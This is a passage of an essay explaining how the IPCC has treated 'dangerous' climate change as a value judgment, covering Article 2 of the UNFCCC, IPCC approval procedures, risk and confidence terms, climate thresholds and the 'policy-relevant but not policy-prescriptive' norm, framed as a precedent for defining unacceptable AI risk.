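# How the IPCC treats "dangerous" climate change as a value judgment, and what this offers for defining unacceptable AI risk

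## Article 2 and the body asked to inform it

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the 1992 treaty that underlies international climate negotiations. In it, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has worked without a definition for three decades. It holds that calling a climate outcome dangerous requires a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what matters, how much it matters, or what is acceptable. Evidence can inform such a judgment but cannot settle it. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question when they decide which AI risks are unacceptable, and the IPCC's experience is one of the few precedents they can study.

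### The text of the treaty

Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* sets the treaty's objective, which is for governments to stabilise atmospheric greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". "Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Because the atmosphere mixes these gases, the target concentration is in effect one number for the whole planet.

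Article 2's second sentence adds three tests. Governments should reach the stabilisation level within a time-frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, ensures that "food production is not threatened", and allows sustainable economic development. As written, these tests concern how fast stabilisation happens, but the IPCC has also used them as criteria for danger itself. A government could use the development test to object to climate damage, or to emission cuts so steep that they stop a poor country from growing.

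In a 2004 concept paper, which the IPCC (2009) later reissued with a history of its work on Article 2, Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov wrote that researchers could evaluate all three tests scientifically "to varying degrees", but that the tests are also policy goals. Whether a region's food supply is under threat depends partly on how well its people can adapt, which depends on how they perceive and respond to climate change. Sustainable development is harder still to evaluate, because it has competing definitions, and studies of crop yields cannot settle which one a government should adopt. Some people want to sustain particular things, such as a species or a resource, while others want to sustain productive capacity and are optimistic about finding substitutes for whatever disappears.

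Article 1 of the UNFCCC defines nine terms, including "emissions" and "sink", but not "dangerous". The closest defined term is "adverse effects of climate change", which covers changes in the physical environment or in living things that have "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, social and economic systems, or human health and welfare. This definition helps identify which kinds of harm are relevant, but not how much harm is dangerous, since "significant" is just as open as "dangerous".

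### Who decides and who assesses

The IPCC (2007) described interpreting Article 2 as ultimately the obligation of the Conference of the Parties, the yearly meeting of the governments that have joined the treaty. Governments have come closest to meeting that obligation with the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which is to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Agreement is hard to reach because the conference works by consensus. Its November 2026 meeting in Antalya ended without an overall decision after a small group of countries blocked language on fossil fuels (European Parliament Research, *COP31 climate change conference*, 2026).

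The IPCC has a different job. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member states. By its own account the IPCC conducts no research and monitors no climate data. Its authors read what other scientists have published and assess what it amounts to. They work in three groups, whose remits the IPCC lists as follows:

- Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change.
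- Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability.
- Working Group III covers mitigation, which means limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions.

A synthesis report then combines the three, and the whole set makes up an assessment report. The Sixth Assessment Report came out between 2021 and 2023. Authors are now preparing the Seventh, but the member governments cannot agree on when it should appear. They suspended a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 without settling this, according to the Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning comes*. The United States, which had been the panel's largest funder, had left that January.

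Working Group II produces most of the material on danger, including the "reasons for concern", five categories of climate risk that the IPCC has used since 2001.

Authors, reviewers and government delegates all shape a report, at different stages and with different powers, under procedures set out by the IPCC (2013). Governments agree the outline of a report before anyone writes it, and both governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected officers of each working group then choose the authors, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions. The authors are unpaid. Their task is synthesis, and they must identify conflicting views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for each.

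Experts comment on the first draft, and both governments and experts comment on the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot oversee material they wrote. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can check what a government asked for in a chapter and how the authors responded.

At the end, the delegates meet in plenary session, and here the procedure splits. They *accept* the chapters, which means they endorse them as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without going through the wording. The cover of the full report has to carry the notice "not approved in detail", and the content remains the responsibility of the lead authors. But delegates *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front, and approval means discussion and agreement line by line. Authors are on hand to make sure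 that the summary stays consistent with the chapters. The correction can also run the other way. Once delegates have accepted a chapter, the only changes of substance that its authors may make are those needed to match the summary. (The synthesis report has an intermediate procedure, *adoption*, under which delegates go through its longer text section by section, roughly a page or less at a time.)

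The IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013) commit delegates to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they fail, the report explains the differing views, and any government can ask to have its own recorded. A delegation that dislikes a sentence in the summary therefore has considerable leverage over it. The book chapter *politics of approval* presents the approval session as governments' last opportunity to contain, control or elevate the meaning of the text. They often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. In 2007 a well-known diagram of climate risks was left out of the summary.

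It therefore matters which part of a report someone quotes. A sentence from a chapter expresses its authors' judgment after review, but every government in the room has also accepted each sentence in the Summary for Policymakers. That acceptance gives the summary's wording more political weight, though it may also have made it less precise.

### Risk, confidence and likelihood

The IPCC usually writes about risk rather than danger, and it uses the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for IPCC authors, defines risk at its core as "the potential for adverse consequences" for human or ecological systems. For the impacts of climate change, risk has three components. The *hazard* is the climatic event or trend, such as a flood. *Exposure* is the presence of people or things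 the hazard could affect, such as houses on a flood plain. *Vulnerability* is how badly the hazard would affect them, which depends on factors such as building design and early warning.

All three can change. Floods can become more frequent without flood risk rising, since a town can move its houses or raise its river banks, and river management has reduced flood risk in many parts of the world. The note therefore tells authors not to use "flood risk" when they have only studied how often floods occur. It also tells them to state their assumptions about future society, because these can alter the size of a risk and even whether it rises or falls.

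Since the Sixth Assessment Report, the definition has also covered risks from *responses* to climate change. A policy might fail to achieve its purpose or do damage elsewhere. For example, planting energy crops on a very large scale could threaten food supplies by increasing demand for land. This addition is important for applying Article 2 because it lets the dangers of acting be considered alongside those of not acting.

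The definition still depends on values. An outcome is "adverse" only for someone, and Reisinger and colleagues ask authors to make clear for whom and under what assumptions. Working Group I adopted a more neutral term, "climatic impact driver", for events and trends that may be harmful or beneficial. Reisinger and colleagues also state explicitly that weighing risks against each other rests on value judgments, including the judgment that a risk is manageable, intolerable or existential.

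Authors also have two fixed vocabularies for uncertainty. *Confidence* expresses how solid a finding is, in five steps from very low to very high. It depends on the strength of the evidence and on how far the studies agree. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, and authors use it when they can put numbers on an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
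| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Neither vocabulary measures how much harm an outcome would do, which can range from trivial to ruinous at any level of likelihood.

Confidence also depends on how authors phrase a claim. Reisinger and colleagues compare the claim that further warming will increase the risks to some system with the claim that those risks become high at a particular temperature. The first may deserve high confidence even when the amount of change is unclear. Authors can rarely be more confident in the second than they are that the temperature in question would measurably change whatever the risk depends on, such as rainfall. This is awkward for Article 2, because governments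 promised to find a level, and scientists are usually less confident about levels than about whether risks will increase.

One more convention can trip up a reader who compares reports. The IPCC now normally expresses global warming relative to the average of 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. The temperatures attached to the reasons for concern in the Third Assessment Report of 2001 started from 1990 instead, by which time the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C. To compare those figures with current ones, one has to add that amount, so a risk that the 2001 authors placed at 2 °C belongs at about 2.6 °C today. The difference is not academic. The European Union's Copernicus service put September 2026 at 1.63 °C above the 1850–1900 average, the Hindustan Times reported, which is only about 1 °C on the 2001 scale. (A single month is not a long-term average, of course,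 and the IPCC's thresholds refer to sustained warming.)

### The same sea in two countries

An example shows where the factual part of the question stops. Suppose the sea rises by half a metre. One country has money, engineers and high ground behind its coast, so it strengthens its dikes, gives up some farmland and carries on. Another country consists of atolls, low coral islands that stand only a metre or two above the water, and has no high ground to retreat to. Sea walls do little good there because seawater comes up through the porous rock, and salt reaches the wells long before the waves cover the land.

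Much of this is factual, including the contrast between the two countries. Scientists can estimate how likely half a metre of sea-level rise is by a given date and under given emissions. They can count the people who live below the new flood line, price the dikes, and work out roughly when the wells will fail. They may be wrong or have only low confidence in a finding, but better measurements would help. In the IPCC's terms, the hazard is about the same in both places, but exposure and vulnerability are very different.

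People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether half a metre of sea-level rise is dangerous interference. Someone who adds up losses across the world may find that the atolls barely change the total. Someone else may hold that no people should lose their country to other people's emissions, and so judge the rise dangerous because of the atolls alone. They cannot compromise by calling the rise dangerous for one country and safe for the other, because Article 2 provides for a single level of greenhouse gases that both countries have to live with.

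Other questions are of the same type. Would a one-in-ten chance of half a metre be low enough to accept? Would the option to resettle abroad with full compensation make up for the islanders' loss? How much development may richer or larger countries ask poor ones to forgo to prevent it? Research can inform all the answers, for instance by finding out what the islanders want, but somebody still has to decide how much their wishes count.

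In 2007 the IPCC divided the work in roughly this way. Scientists assess which impacts go with which levels of greenhouse gases, and policy-makers evaluate which of those impacts, at which likelihoods, are "significant enough" to be dangerous. The IPCC did not expect the policy-makers' judgment to be final, because scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities change. A later generation could judge the same half metre of sea-level rise differently.

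## How the IPCC divided the question between science and politics

The IPCC had been working towards that division since 1992, the year governments opened the treaty for signature. A resolution by the World Meteorological Organization's Executive Council that July led the panel to take up Article 2, and in October 1994 it held a workshop on the subject in Fortaleza, Brazil. Participants proposed "critical thresholds", levels of change that scientists could determine on scientific grounds. If the climate has such thresholds, and if "dangerous" means crossing one, then scientists could answer most of the question by themselves. The IPCC kept the thresholds, but over the next ten years it became more and more explicit that it was not for scientists to decide whether crossing one counts as "dangerous".

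### From Fortaleza to the 2001 sentence

In the Second Assessment Report's synthesis on Article 2, the IPCC (1995) left policymakers to determine which concentrations of greenhouse gases "might be regarded as" dangerous interference, and described its own task as giving them a sound scientific basis for that decision. The IPCC acknowledged that it could not yet provide the link Article 2 calls for between particular impacts and specific concentrations.

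Representatives of 116 governments approved the synthesis line by line in Rome. They disagreed even about which parts of the treaty to quote, and Kuwait put on record its objection to quoting the paragraph on precaution without the rest of the treaty's principles. The treaty's secretariat seems to have had no objection to the IPCC's account of who decides. The UNFCCC's note for delegates, *Consideration of the Second Assessment Report* (1996), repeated that account almost word for word.

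The best-known statement of the doctrine dates from the Third Assessment Report. Governments submitted questions for its synthesis report, and the IPCC approved nine of them in April 1999 (IPCC, 2001). The first was what scientific, technical and socio-economic analyses can "contribute to the determination" of dangerous interference. Governments therefore built the division of labour into the question by not asking the authors what is dangerous.

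The IPCC's answer changed between July and September 2001. Its *Draft Synthesis Report* (2001) said that the sciences provide essential evidence, and continued, "However, in the end, decisions are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". The version that governments approved, *Climate Change 2001* (2001), replaced "However, in the end" with "At the same time", which places politics beside science instead of after it. The draft listed development, equity and sustainability as things that decision-makers take into account, and the approved version added "uncertainties and risk". Both versions explain that the basis for judging danger varies among regions, but the approved version dropped the draft's statement that the problem "requires a collective global determination".

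The added words matter most for what follows, because they make the handling of uncertainty at least partly a political matter. Regions may judge danger differently, but Article 2 still requires a single level of greenhouse gases. Because of the deletion, the approved text no longer mentions that somebody has to combine the regional judgments.

In January 2003 the IPCC convened 32 experts in Geneva, including people from Greenpeace, ExxonMobil and the US State Department. According to the meeting report in the IPCC's *Proposals for Special Reports, Methodology Reports and Technical Papers* (2003), Yuri Izrael, a vice-chair of the panel, suggested treating as dangerous the levels beyond which changes in the climate and in ecosystems are irreversible. His position was close to the original hope of Fortaleza, and it made danger a physical property that researchers could look for.

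Serguei Semenov showed what such research might produce. He took 3 °C of warming as the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet, a figure from the Third Assessment Report, and calculated which additions of three greenhouse gases would stay within it:

ΔCO₂/300 + ΔCH₄/10 + ΔN₂O/1.5 ≤ 1

The additions are in parts per million (ppm) above the level at the time, and each term is the share of the total allowance that one gas uses. If methane (CH₄) and nitrous oxide (N₂O) stayed unchanged, carbon dioxide could rise by 300 ppm, to roughly 670 ppm. If methane rose by 2 ppm, it would use a fifth of the allowance and leave 240 ppm for carbon dioxide. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the formula depends on a prior choice to protect the ice sheet.

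The Geneva meeting adopted neither Izrael's definition nor Semenov's limit. It offered the panel four options for further work, and the panel decided to treat Article 2 as a theme running through the whole Fourth Assessment Report. A second expert meeting followed in Buenos Aires in May 2004. The organisers circulated part of a speech by the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, included in the IPCC's *The Science to Address UNFCCC Article 2 including Key Vulnerabilities* (2004). Pachauri confined scientists to three subjects: key vulnerabilities, the nature and extent of impacts, and the risk of these impacts under different scenarios. He said that even the question of whether the world had already crossed the danger threshold was "for others to decide".

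### Four steps and two kinds of threshold

The 2004 concept paper by Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov went further than any of these documents in specifying where the line runs. The authors broke the analysis of dangerous climate change into four steps:

- (a) Identify the key elements of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, a monsoon or mountain glaciers.
- (b) Map the links between these elements and human well-being, using several measures of harm.
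- (c) Establish, where feasible, which outcomes for human well-being are critical.
- (d) Calculate the limits on temperature, sea level and so on, or on how fast they change, that correspond to those outcomes.

For a valley that waters its fields from a glacier, step (a) is to identify the glacier, and step (b) is to estimate how much of the summer water is melt and how much of the harvest depends on it. In step (c), somebody decides how large a loss would be critical, perhaps a quarter of the harvest but not a tenth. Step (d) is to calculate the warming that would cause that loss. Because Article 2 concerns gases rather than temperatures, this limit must then be converted into a concentration.

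Patwardhan and colleagues classed steps (a), (b) and (d) and the analysis of uncertainty as scientific assessments. They wrote that value judgments "often play essential roles" in step (c). The word "often" allows for outcomes so bad that hardly anyone would need to deliberate about them, as their distinction between two types of threshold makes clear.

A type I threshold is a target value chosen on a smooth curve. Damage increases gradually, and policymakers decide where it becomes unacceptable. Sea-level rise works this way, so oceanography cannot identify a natural boundary between a tolerable rise and an intolerable one.

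A type II threshold is a physical breakpoint, a level at which some part of the climate system becomes unstable. The parts proposed as candidates included the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Asian monsoons, and the thermohaline circulation, the ocean's large-scale overturning currents. The breakpoint is a fact for researchers to discover, because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

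### What happens to a limit at 90% confidence

Scientists can discover that a breakpoint exists without knowing exactly where it is. Patwardhan and colleagues illustrated this with the Greenland ice sheet. They first supposed that the threshold was known perfectly, with the ice sheet stable at any warming up to 3 °C and unstable at anything above. On a graph, the probability of losing the ice sheet would stay at zero up to 3 °C and then jump to one.

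No model is that precise, so the authors replaced the stair with a smooth curve that rises gradually with temperature. To read a limit off such a curve, one must first say how sure one wants to be. At 90% confidence there are two answers. Below about 1 °C of warming, the ice sheet stays within its threshold with more than 90% probability. Above about 5 °C, it passes the threshold with more than 90% probability. The single limit of 3 °C has become a zone of uncertainty 4 °C wide. (The authors chose these numbers for illustration. They are not an estimate for Greenland.)

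The authors considered only the 90% level and gave no equation for their curve. But suppose that the uncertainty is bell-shaped (a normal distribution), centred on 3 °C and just wide enough to reproduce their two limits. Other levels of confidence then give other zones:

| Confidence required | Ice sheet safe below | Ice sheet lost above |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2.4 °C | 3.6 °C |
| 80% | 1.7 °C | 4.3 °C |
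| 90% | 1.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 95% | 0.4 °C | 5.6 °C |
| 99% | no warming is safe enough | 6.6 °C |

The rows differ only in how much certainty they require, yet this moves the "safe" limit from 2.4 °C of warming to none, with the same ice and the same evidence. Glaciology cannot determine which row is right, because how much certainty to require depends on how bad it would be to lose the ice sheet and on what people would have to give up to protect it.

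Governments also have to choose which end of the zone to act on. One that stops warming at the lower end of the 90% zone accepts about a one-in-ten chance of losing the ice sheet, while one that waits for the upper end accepts about a nine-in-ten chance. If the second government waits because it wants proof before imposing costs on its citizens, it is deciding that they should bear the risk until the proof arrives, even though its reason can sound like scientific caution.

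Patwardhan and colleagues saw much of this. They called the choice between the lower and the upper value "still problematic" and described setting acceptable risk as a mixture of factual and normative processes. I think the consequence is larger than their list of steps suggests, because scientists can draw the curve but can only compute a limit in step (d) once someone has given them a tolerable probability of being wrong.

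Converting temperatures into greenhouse gas concentrations widens the range further. The climate models in the Third Assessment Report warmed by between 1.5 °C and about 4 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If the true figure is 1.5 °C, it would take two doublings from the pre-industrial 280 ppm, to 1,120 ppm, to eventually produce 3 °C of warming. If it is 4 °C, about 470 ppm would be enough. A policymaker who wants the single level that Article 2 mentions has to choose how much risk to tolerate here too.

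### How scientific the scientific steps are

An element of the climate system is "key" because something that matters depends on it, so nobody can finish step (a) without some view of what matters. Someone who ranks elements by their effect on world income may leave out a stretch of permafrost that someone else includes because a few villages stand on it. The IPCC came to acknowledge this openly in the Fourth Assessment Report, where Working Group II wrote that choices about which vulnerabilities are "key" "necessarily involve value judgements".

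The paper's own screening raises a similar problem. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus because human activity has virtually no chance of causing one, and few people would object to that. But they also considered only events with a "non-negligible" chance, and what counts as negligible surely depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a spoiled harvest in one valley is negligible, but the same chance of agriculture ending may not be.

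The choice of time horizon is also a value judgment. In a first draft for the synthesis of the Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated that the near-complete loss of the Greenland ice sheet would take a millennium or more and raise sea levels by up to seven metres. Anyone who lists Greenland as a key element therefore assumes that people living a thousand years from now matter.

Value judgments also enter at step (b), since a kind of harm that analysts leave out of their measures cannot turn up as a critical outcome in step (c). The paper suggests five measures, from money to the distribution of losses. It asks analysts to keep these separate at first and then to give a "traceable account" of how they combined them. The account does not remove the value judgments, but it allows a reader who disagrees with the weights to substitute others.

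The division therefore works better when it separates two kinds of question than when it assigns whole steps to scientists or politicians. Most of the work in (a), (b) and (d) is still ordinary research. Governments can also supply some of the missing value judgments beforehand, as they did when they chose the nine questions in 1999. When they do, the work goes back and forth between scientists and politicians, and scientists no longer finish before politicians begin.

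The paper's claim about physical breakpoints is a harder case. Patwardhan and colleagues judged it "very likely" that "virtually all policy-makers" would find changes of such scale and irreversibility unacceptable, and concluded that these changes would "thus qualify" as dangerous. They offered no survey or vote in support. Their judgment is a prediction about what policymakers value and could be tested by asking them, although "very likely" is a term the IPCC uses for findings about the climate.

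The prediction may well be right, but under the IPCC's own doctrine, the loss of an ice sheet would be dangerous because policymakers agreed that it was. Research shows only that the loss would be enormous and permanent. The claim also leaves out probability and cost. A finance minister can sincerely call the loss of Greenland's ice unacceptable and still refuse to pay for cutting its probability from 10% to 5%.

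Pachauri's speech, which the IPCC printed in the same meeting report as the concept paper, gives a reason for doubt. He imagined people concluding that "even the disappearance of small island states is not dangerous", because their populations could move elsewhere. He pointed out that science could not refute this view, though he did not defend it. The melting of Greenland's ice would submerge the same islands, and a policymaker who can accept their loss within a century could presumably accept it over a thousand years.

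### Definitions from outside the IPCC

Others were more willing to name a number, and Working Group III of the IPCC reviewed several attempts in its 2007 report. In the late 1980s, an advisory group set up by international scientific and UN bodies proposed an upper limit of 2 °C, beyond which it expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to increase rapidly. In 2005, the European Union's heads of government agreed on a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. In 2006, James Hansen and colleagues concluded that warming of more than 1 °C above the level of 2000 "will constitute 'dangerous' climate change", judging by sea level and the extermination of species.

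The two expert proposals draw on real evidence, but each depends on a choice about which losses to judge by. The European limit differs because elected leaders adopted it and could be held accountable for it, although it bound nobody outside the Union. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, blurred this difference when he asked in a speech what level of greenhouse gases is "self-evidently too much", as if setting a limit required no value judgment. According to RealClimate's *Exeter conference* (2005), his speech led to a scientific conference on avoiding dangerous climate change.

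Academic writers spent more effort on what a definition would need. In *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001), Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers cannot judge danger without probabilities, and he wanted the IPCC to estimate how likely its emissions scenarios were. The Third Assessment Report had given a range of possible warming by 2100 without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. Schneider wanted more from the scientists so that the political judgment would be better informed. He later repeated the complaint in the concept paper, which he co-wrote.

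In *Defining and experiencing dangerous climate change* (2004), Suraje Dessai and colleagues contrasted external definitions of danger, which experts derive from physical or social limits, with internal ones, which start from people's own experience and perception of insecurity. The four steps produce an external definition, except for whatever enters at step (c). If Dessai and colleagues are right, villagers' sense that their life has become untenable is part of what "dangerous" means, and researchers would need to ask about it early on.

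In *Defining dangerous anthropogenic interference* (2005), Michael Oppenheimer examined the disintegration of the major ice sheets, which is a clear example of a type II threshold and the strongest candidate for a purely scientific definition of danger. He argued that the long timescales, the uncertainty and the unreliable progress of learning rule out a definition based on natural science alone. So a physical breakpoint can help people decide what to avoid, but they still have to judge how soon, how certain and how severe a loss must be before they act.

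### The wording since 2007

The IPCC kept its 2001 sentence and gradually qualified it. Working Group II quoted it in full in 2007, but the Summary for Policymakers of that year's synthesis report has a milder version, in which determining what is dangerous "involves value judgements". Changing "are" to "involves" is an improvement, since nobody judges danger by values alone. The summary's next sentence, which the IPCC also reproduced in its 2009 history, has science helping to structure the value judgment as well as inform it, by "providing criteria for judging which vulnerabilities might be labelled 'key'".

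During preparations for the Fifth Assessment Report, a speaker listed "research challenges" related to Article 2, according to an IPCC progress report. One was whether the impacts already observed might amount to dangerous interference. Another was how confident one should be before highlighting an impact as possibly dangerous. By Pachauri's standard, the first is not a research question, and the Greenland illustration shows why research cannot settle the second.

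In the first draft of the 2014 synthesis report, the IPCC authors wrote that calling a level of risk dangerous involves "both risk assessment and value judgments". Governments approved a statement that included both in that year's Working Group II summary. The draft's authors declined to say which level is dangerous. They opened with the governments' 2010 decision to stay below 2 °C, then sorted the risks into bands of warming from about 1 to 2 °C, from 2 to 4 °C, and above 4 °C. The first two bands meet at the governments' limit, so a political choice had probably begun to shape how scientists laid out the evidence.

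The IPCC treats deciding what counts as "dangerous" climate change, a word the treaty leaves undefined, as a value judgment. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the guidance note by Reisinger and colleagues extended this position to any judgment of how tolerable a risk is.

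## What "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" permits

If governments are to decide what is dangerous, the IPCC's authors need to know how close their own sentences may come to that decision. The panel adopted a rule in Vienna in October 1998, in the second paragraph of its governing principles. Reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", the IPCC wrote there, although they may need to deal objectively with factors "relevant to the application of particular policies". The better-known formula, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", appears in the communications strategy, where the IPCC (2018) calls it "an essential quality" of its work. (The United Nations gave its scientific panel on AI a similar mandate.)

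Being "policy-neutral" is different from being "not policy-prescriptive". A report is not prescriptive if it doesn't tell governments what to do. To be neutral, it would have to contain nothing that favours one policy over another, which is much harder because facts favour some policies over others. The finding that a dike will fail favours repairing it, at least for anyone who wants the land behind it to stay dry. The IPCC has tended to treat the two terms as equivalent. In a 2013 description of itself, quoted in Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, it called its work "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

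### Why governments wanted the norm

During the first assessment, from 1988 to 1990, governments used Working Group III to debate policy alternatives, so the same body was assessing the problem and bargaining over the response. Several developing countries were unhappy with this. Mahony recounts that participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs, and that these developing countries did not want such a forum to become the main place for designing climate policy. In 1990 governments set up a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the UNFCCC, and from then on the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a scientific body. The norm against prescribing policy therefore protected governments with few participating experts from recommendations written mainly by other countries' experts.

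Governments also control the process, from the outline of a report to the last line of its summary. Under the principles, a working group's conclusion is not an official IPCC view until governments accept it in plenary. A recommendation to close coal mines would therefore need the assent of governments that own coal mines. If they all agreed, the result would be a climate agreement, which governments already negotiate through the Conference of the Parties.

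The IPCC's principles also address disagreement about ends. Governments' differences over policy go into the minutes of the session, while differences over scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go into the scientific document itself. This keeps political disputes out of the assessment, provided that someone can tell which disputes are political.

Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors for *A Model at its Limits*. They describe how IPCC authors can resist a government's edit to the summary if it contradicts the chapters, and how governments can resist an author's sentence if it tells them what to do.

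### From finding to recommendation

The two quotations below illustrate what the norm permits. Both come from assessment reports, and the IPCC reprinted them in its 2009 history of its work on Article 2.

| Form | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | A warming world "could increase the risk of abrupt and non-linear changes" to ecosystems | Third Assessment Report |
| Conditional statement | "Delayed emission reductions significantly constrain the opportunities to achieve lower stabilisation levels" | Fourth Assessment Report |
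| Prescription | Governments should reduce emissions without delay | Invented for contrast |

A government can accept the bare finding and do nothing about it. The conditional statement is more useful, because it warns anyone who wants a low level of greenhouse gases that waiting may put it out of reach. A government that doesn't want a low level can accept it too, since it commits nobody. To get from there to the prescription, one has to add that a low level is worth what it costs. That is the value judgment the 2001 synthesis report left to politics. (The IPCC does use the word "should" freely when it addresses its own authors.)

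Conditional statements can also include numbers. In the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases at between 710 and 445 ppm would change world output in 2050 by between a 1% gain and a 5.5% loss. It added that every level it had assessed was achievable with technologies already on the market or expected to be within decades, "assuming appropriate and effective incentives are in place". Carbon budgets are also conditional. Scientists estimate how much carbon dioxide the world can emit in total before it passes a given temperature, then subtract what it has emitted so far, but they leave the choice of temperature to others.

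The form probably became standard because it lets authors say something a minister can use, while governments with opposed aims can still approve it line by line. It also fits what Helgeson, Parker and Tuana, in *How uncertainty interacts with ethical values in climate change research*, describe as a common view of decision-making, in which scientists spell out the probable consequences of each option and ethical judgments determine which consequences are best. After the Paris Agreement, governments had a temperature goal of their own to put into the first half of the sentence, and the IPCC's 1.5 °C report follows that pattern.

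However, the condition doesn't always keep a statement from being prescriptive. For a government already committed to a limit, "this limit requires that policy" is effectively advice. Governments can also exploit the missing "should". At the December 2023 climate conference, the United Arab Emirates, which held the presidency, claimed that there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to stay below 1.5 °C. *The global politics of scientific consensus* attributes the UAE's ability to say so partly to the IPCC's latest report.

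Governments do not always treat a factual statement as neutral. In April 2014 they removed material from the Working Group III summary that grouped countries by income, though it stayed in the full report. It showed that industrialised countries' emissions had flattened in the previous decade while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. The material recommended no policy, but it bore on who should cut emissions next, and a new climate agreement was under negotiation. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, quotes Robert Stavins, one of the report's coordinating authors, who complained that governments treated any text at odds with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors nevertheless defended government approval, because it is what distinguishes the IPCC's work from many other technical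 reports.

### The ethics chapter of 2014

The same Working Group III report also included a chapter on ethical questions. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) says the chapter was meant to make this side of the climate debate "more transparent and explicit". Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, co-chaired the working group, so he was describing his own project. The chapter covered matters such as responsibility for past emissions and how much weight to give future people's interests, and it laid out competing positions without choosing one for governments.

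An ethics chapter can set out the reasons for different discount rates side by side. Economists who compare costs at different dates usually reduce the value of a future harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate of 1%, a harm of $1 million a century from now counts as about $370,000 today. At 4% it counts as about $20,000, so the harm counts about nineteen times as much at the lower rate. A modeller who wants a single figure for the cost of climate change still has to pick one rate. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that economists who use a single discount rate may be treating a value as a fixed criterion that is not open to discussion. The chapter's explanation helps readers only if they can also find out which rate was used for the figures in the other chapters.

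### Pathways as maps

Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted to go further than adding a chapter. They object to what they call the decisionist model, in which politicians choose the objectives and researchers work out the means, supposedly without making value judgments. The standard conditional statement fits this model closely. They argue that the model excludes research from the critical discussion of objectives such as the 2 °C goal. They also think it misdescribes research, since words like "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability" carry value judgments.

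Their alternative builds on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people can judge an objective only once they know what pursuing it would do. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to stay below 2 °C at the lowest cost and chooses carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route turns out to include a great deal of bioenergy. Growing the crops takes land, which raises greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere and may push up food prices. Food security, which was not an original objective, now has to become one. After weighing everything again, people might want different policies, or they might revise the 2 °C goal itself.

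An assessment like this would therefore describe several pathways, each with its objectives, means and consequences, including side effects. Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest comparing worlds that warm by 1.5 °C, 2 °C and 3.5 °C. Researchers would work out the pathways together with the people affected, the public would debate them, and elected politicians would choose one. Some years later, researchers would check what the chosen policies had done. Experts would need to agree only on whether the description of each pathway is sound, not on which pathway is best.

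The proposal is attractive because it opens the assumed goal to revision. A reader told only what 2 °C requires has no reason to reconsider 2 °C, but might do so after seeing it compared with other limits and their side effects. Once several workable routes are published, a minister can also no longer present an unpopular policy as the only one science allows.

### Whether a map can be neutral

Someone has to decide which policy pathways the IPCC presents. Joyce Havstad, a philosopher of biology, and Matthew Brown address this problem in three papers, which Brown (2017) announced together. In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC*, they argue that the panel's claim to be policy-neutral is extremely misleading, and that misunderstandings of it have damaged the panel's work and image. They also suggest a reading of "neutrality" that fits the IPCC's practice and that it could defend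 as a goal. A broader objection is that experts take sides by choosing and describing the pathways, however many they offer.

This objection rests partly on an older argument about "inductive risk". A scientist who accepts a hypothesis might be wrong, so deciding how much evidence is enough means weighing the harm a mistake would do. The Greenland ice sheet example shows this, since the "safe" limit changed with the confidence required. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model seems to answer the objection, because assessors present alternatives and leave the choice to policymakers. *Climate science advice and values*, a student thesis on their model, argues that this fails because the problem is too complex and every decision along the way involves values.

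Suppose a pathway depends on twenty modelling choices, each with two defensible answers. A complete map would then need 2²⁰ pathways, more than a million. Assessors will publish only a handful, and they will have settled most of the twenty choices before any policymaker sees the result. Elabbar (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing assessors to museum curators. He argues that because assessors must select, the principle that advisers should preserve the autonomy of those they advise can give them only limited guidance.

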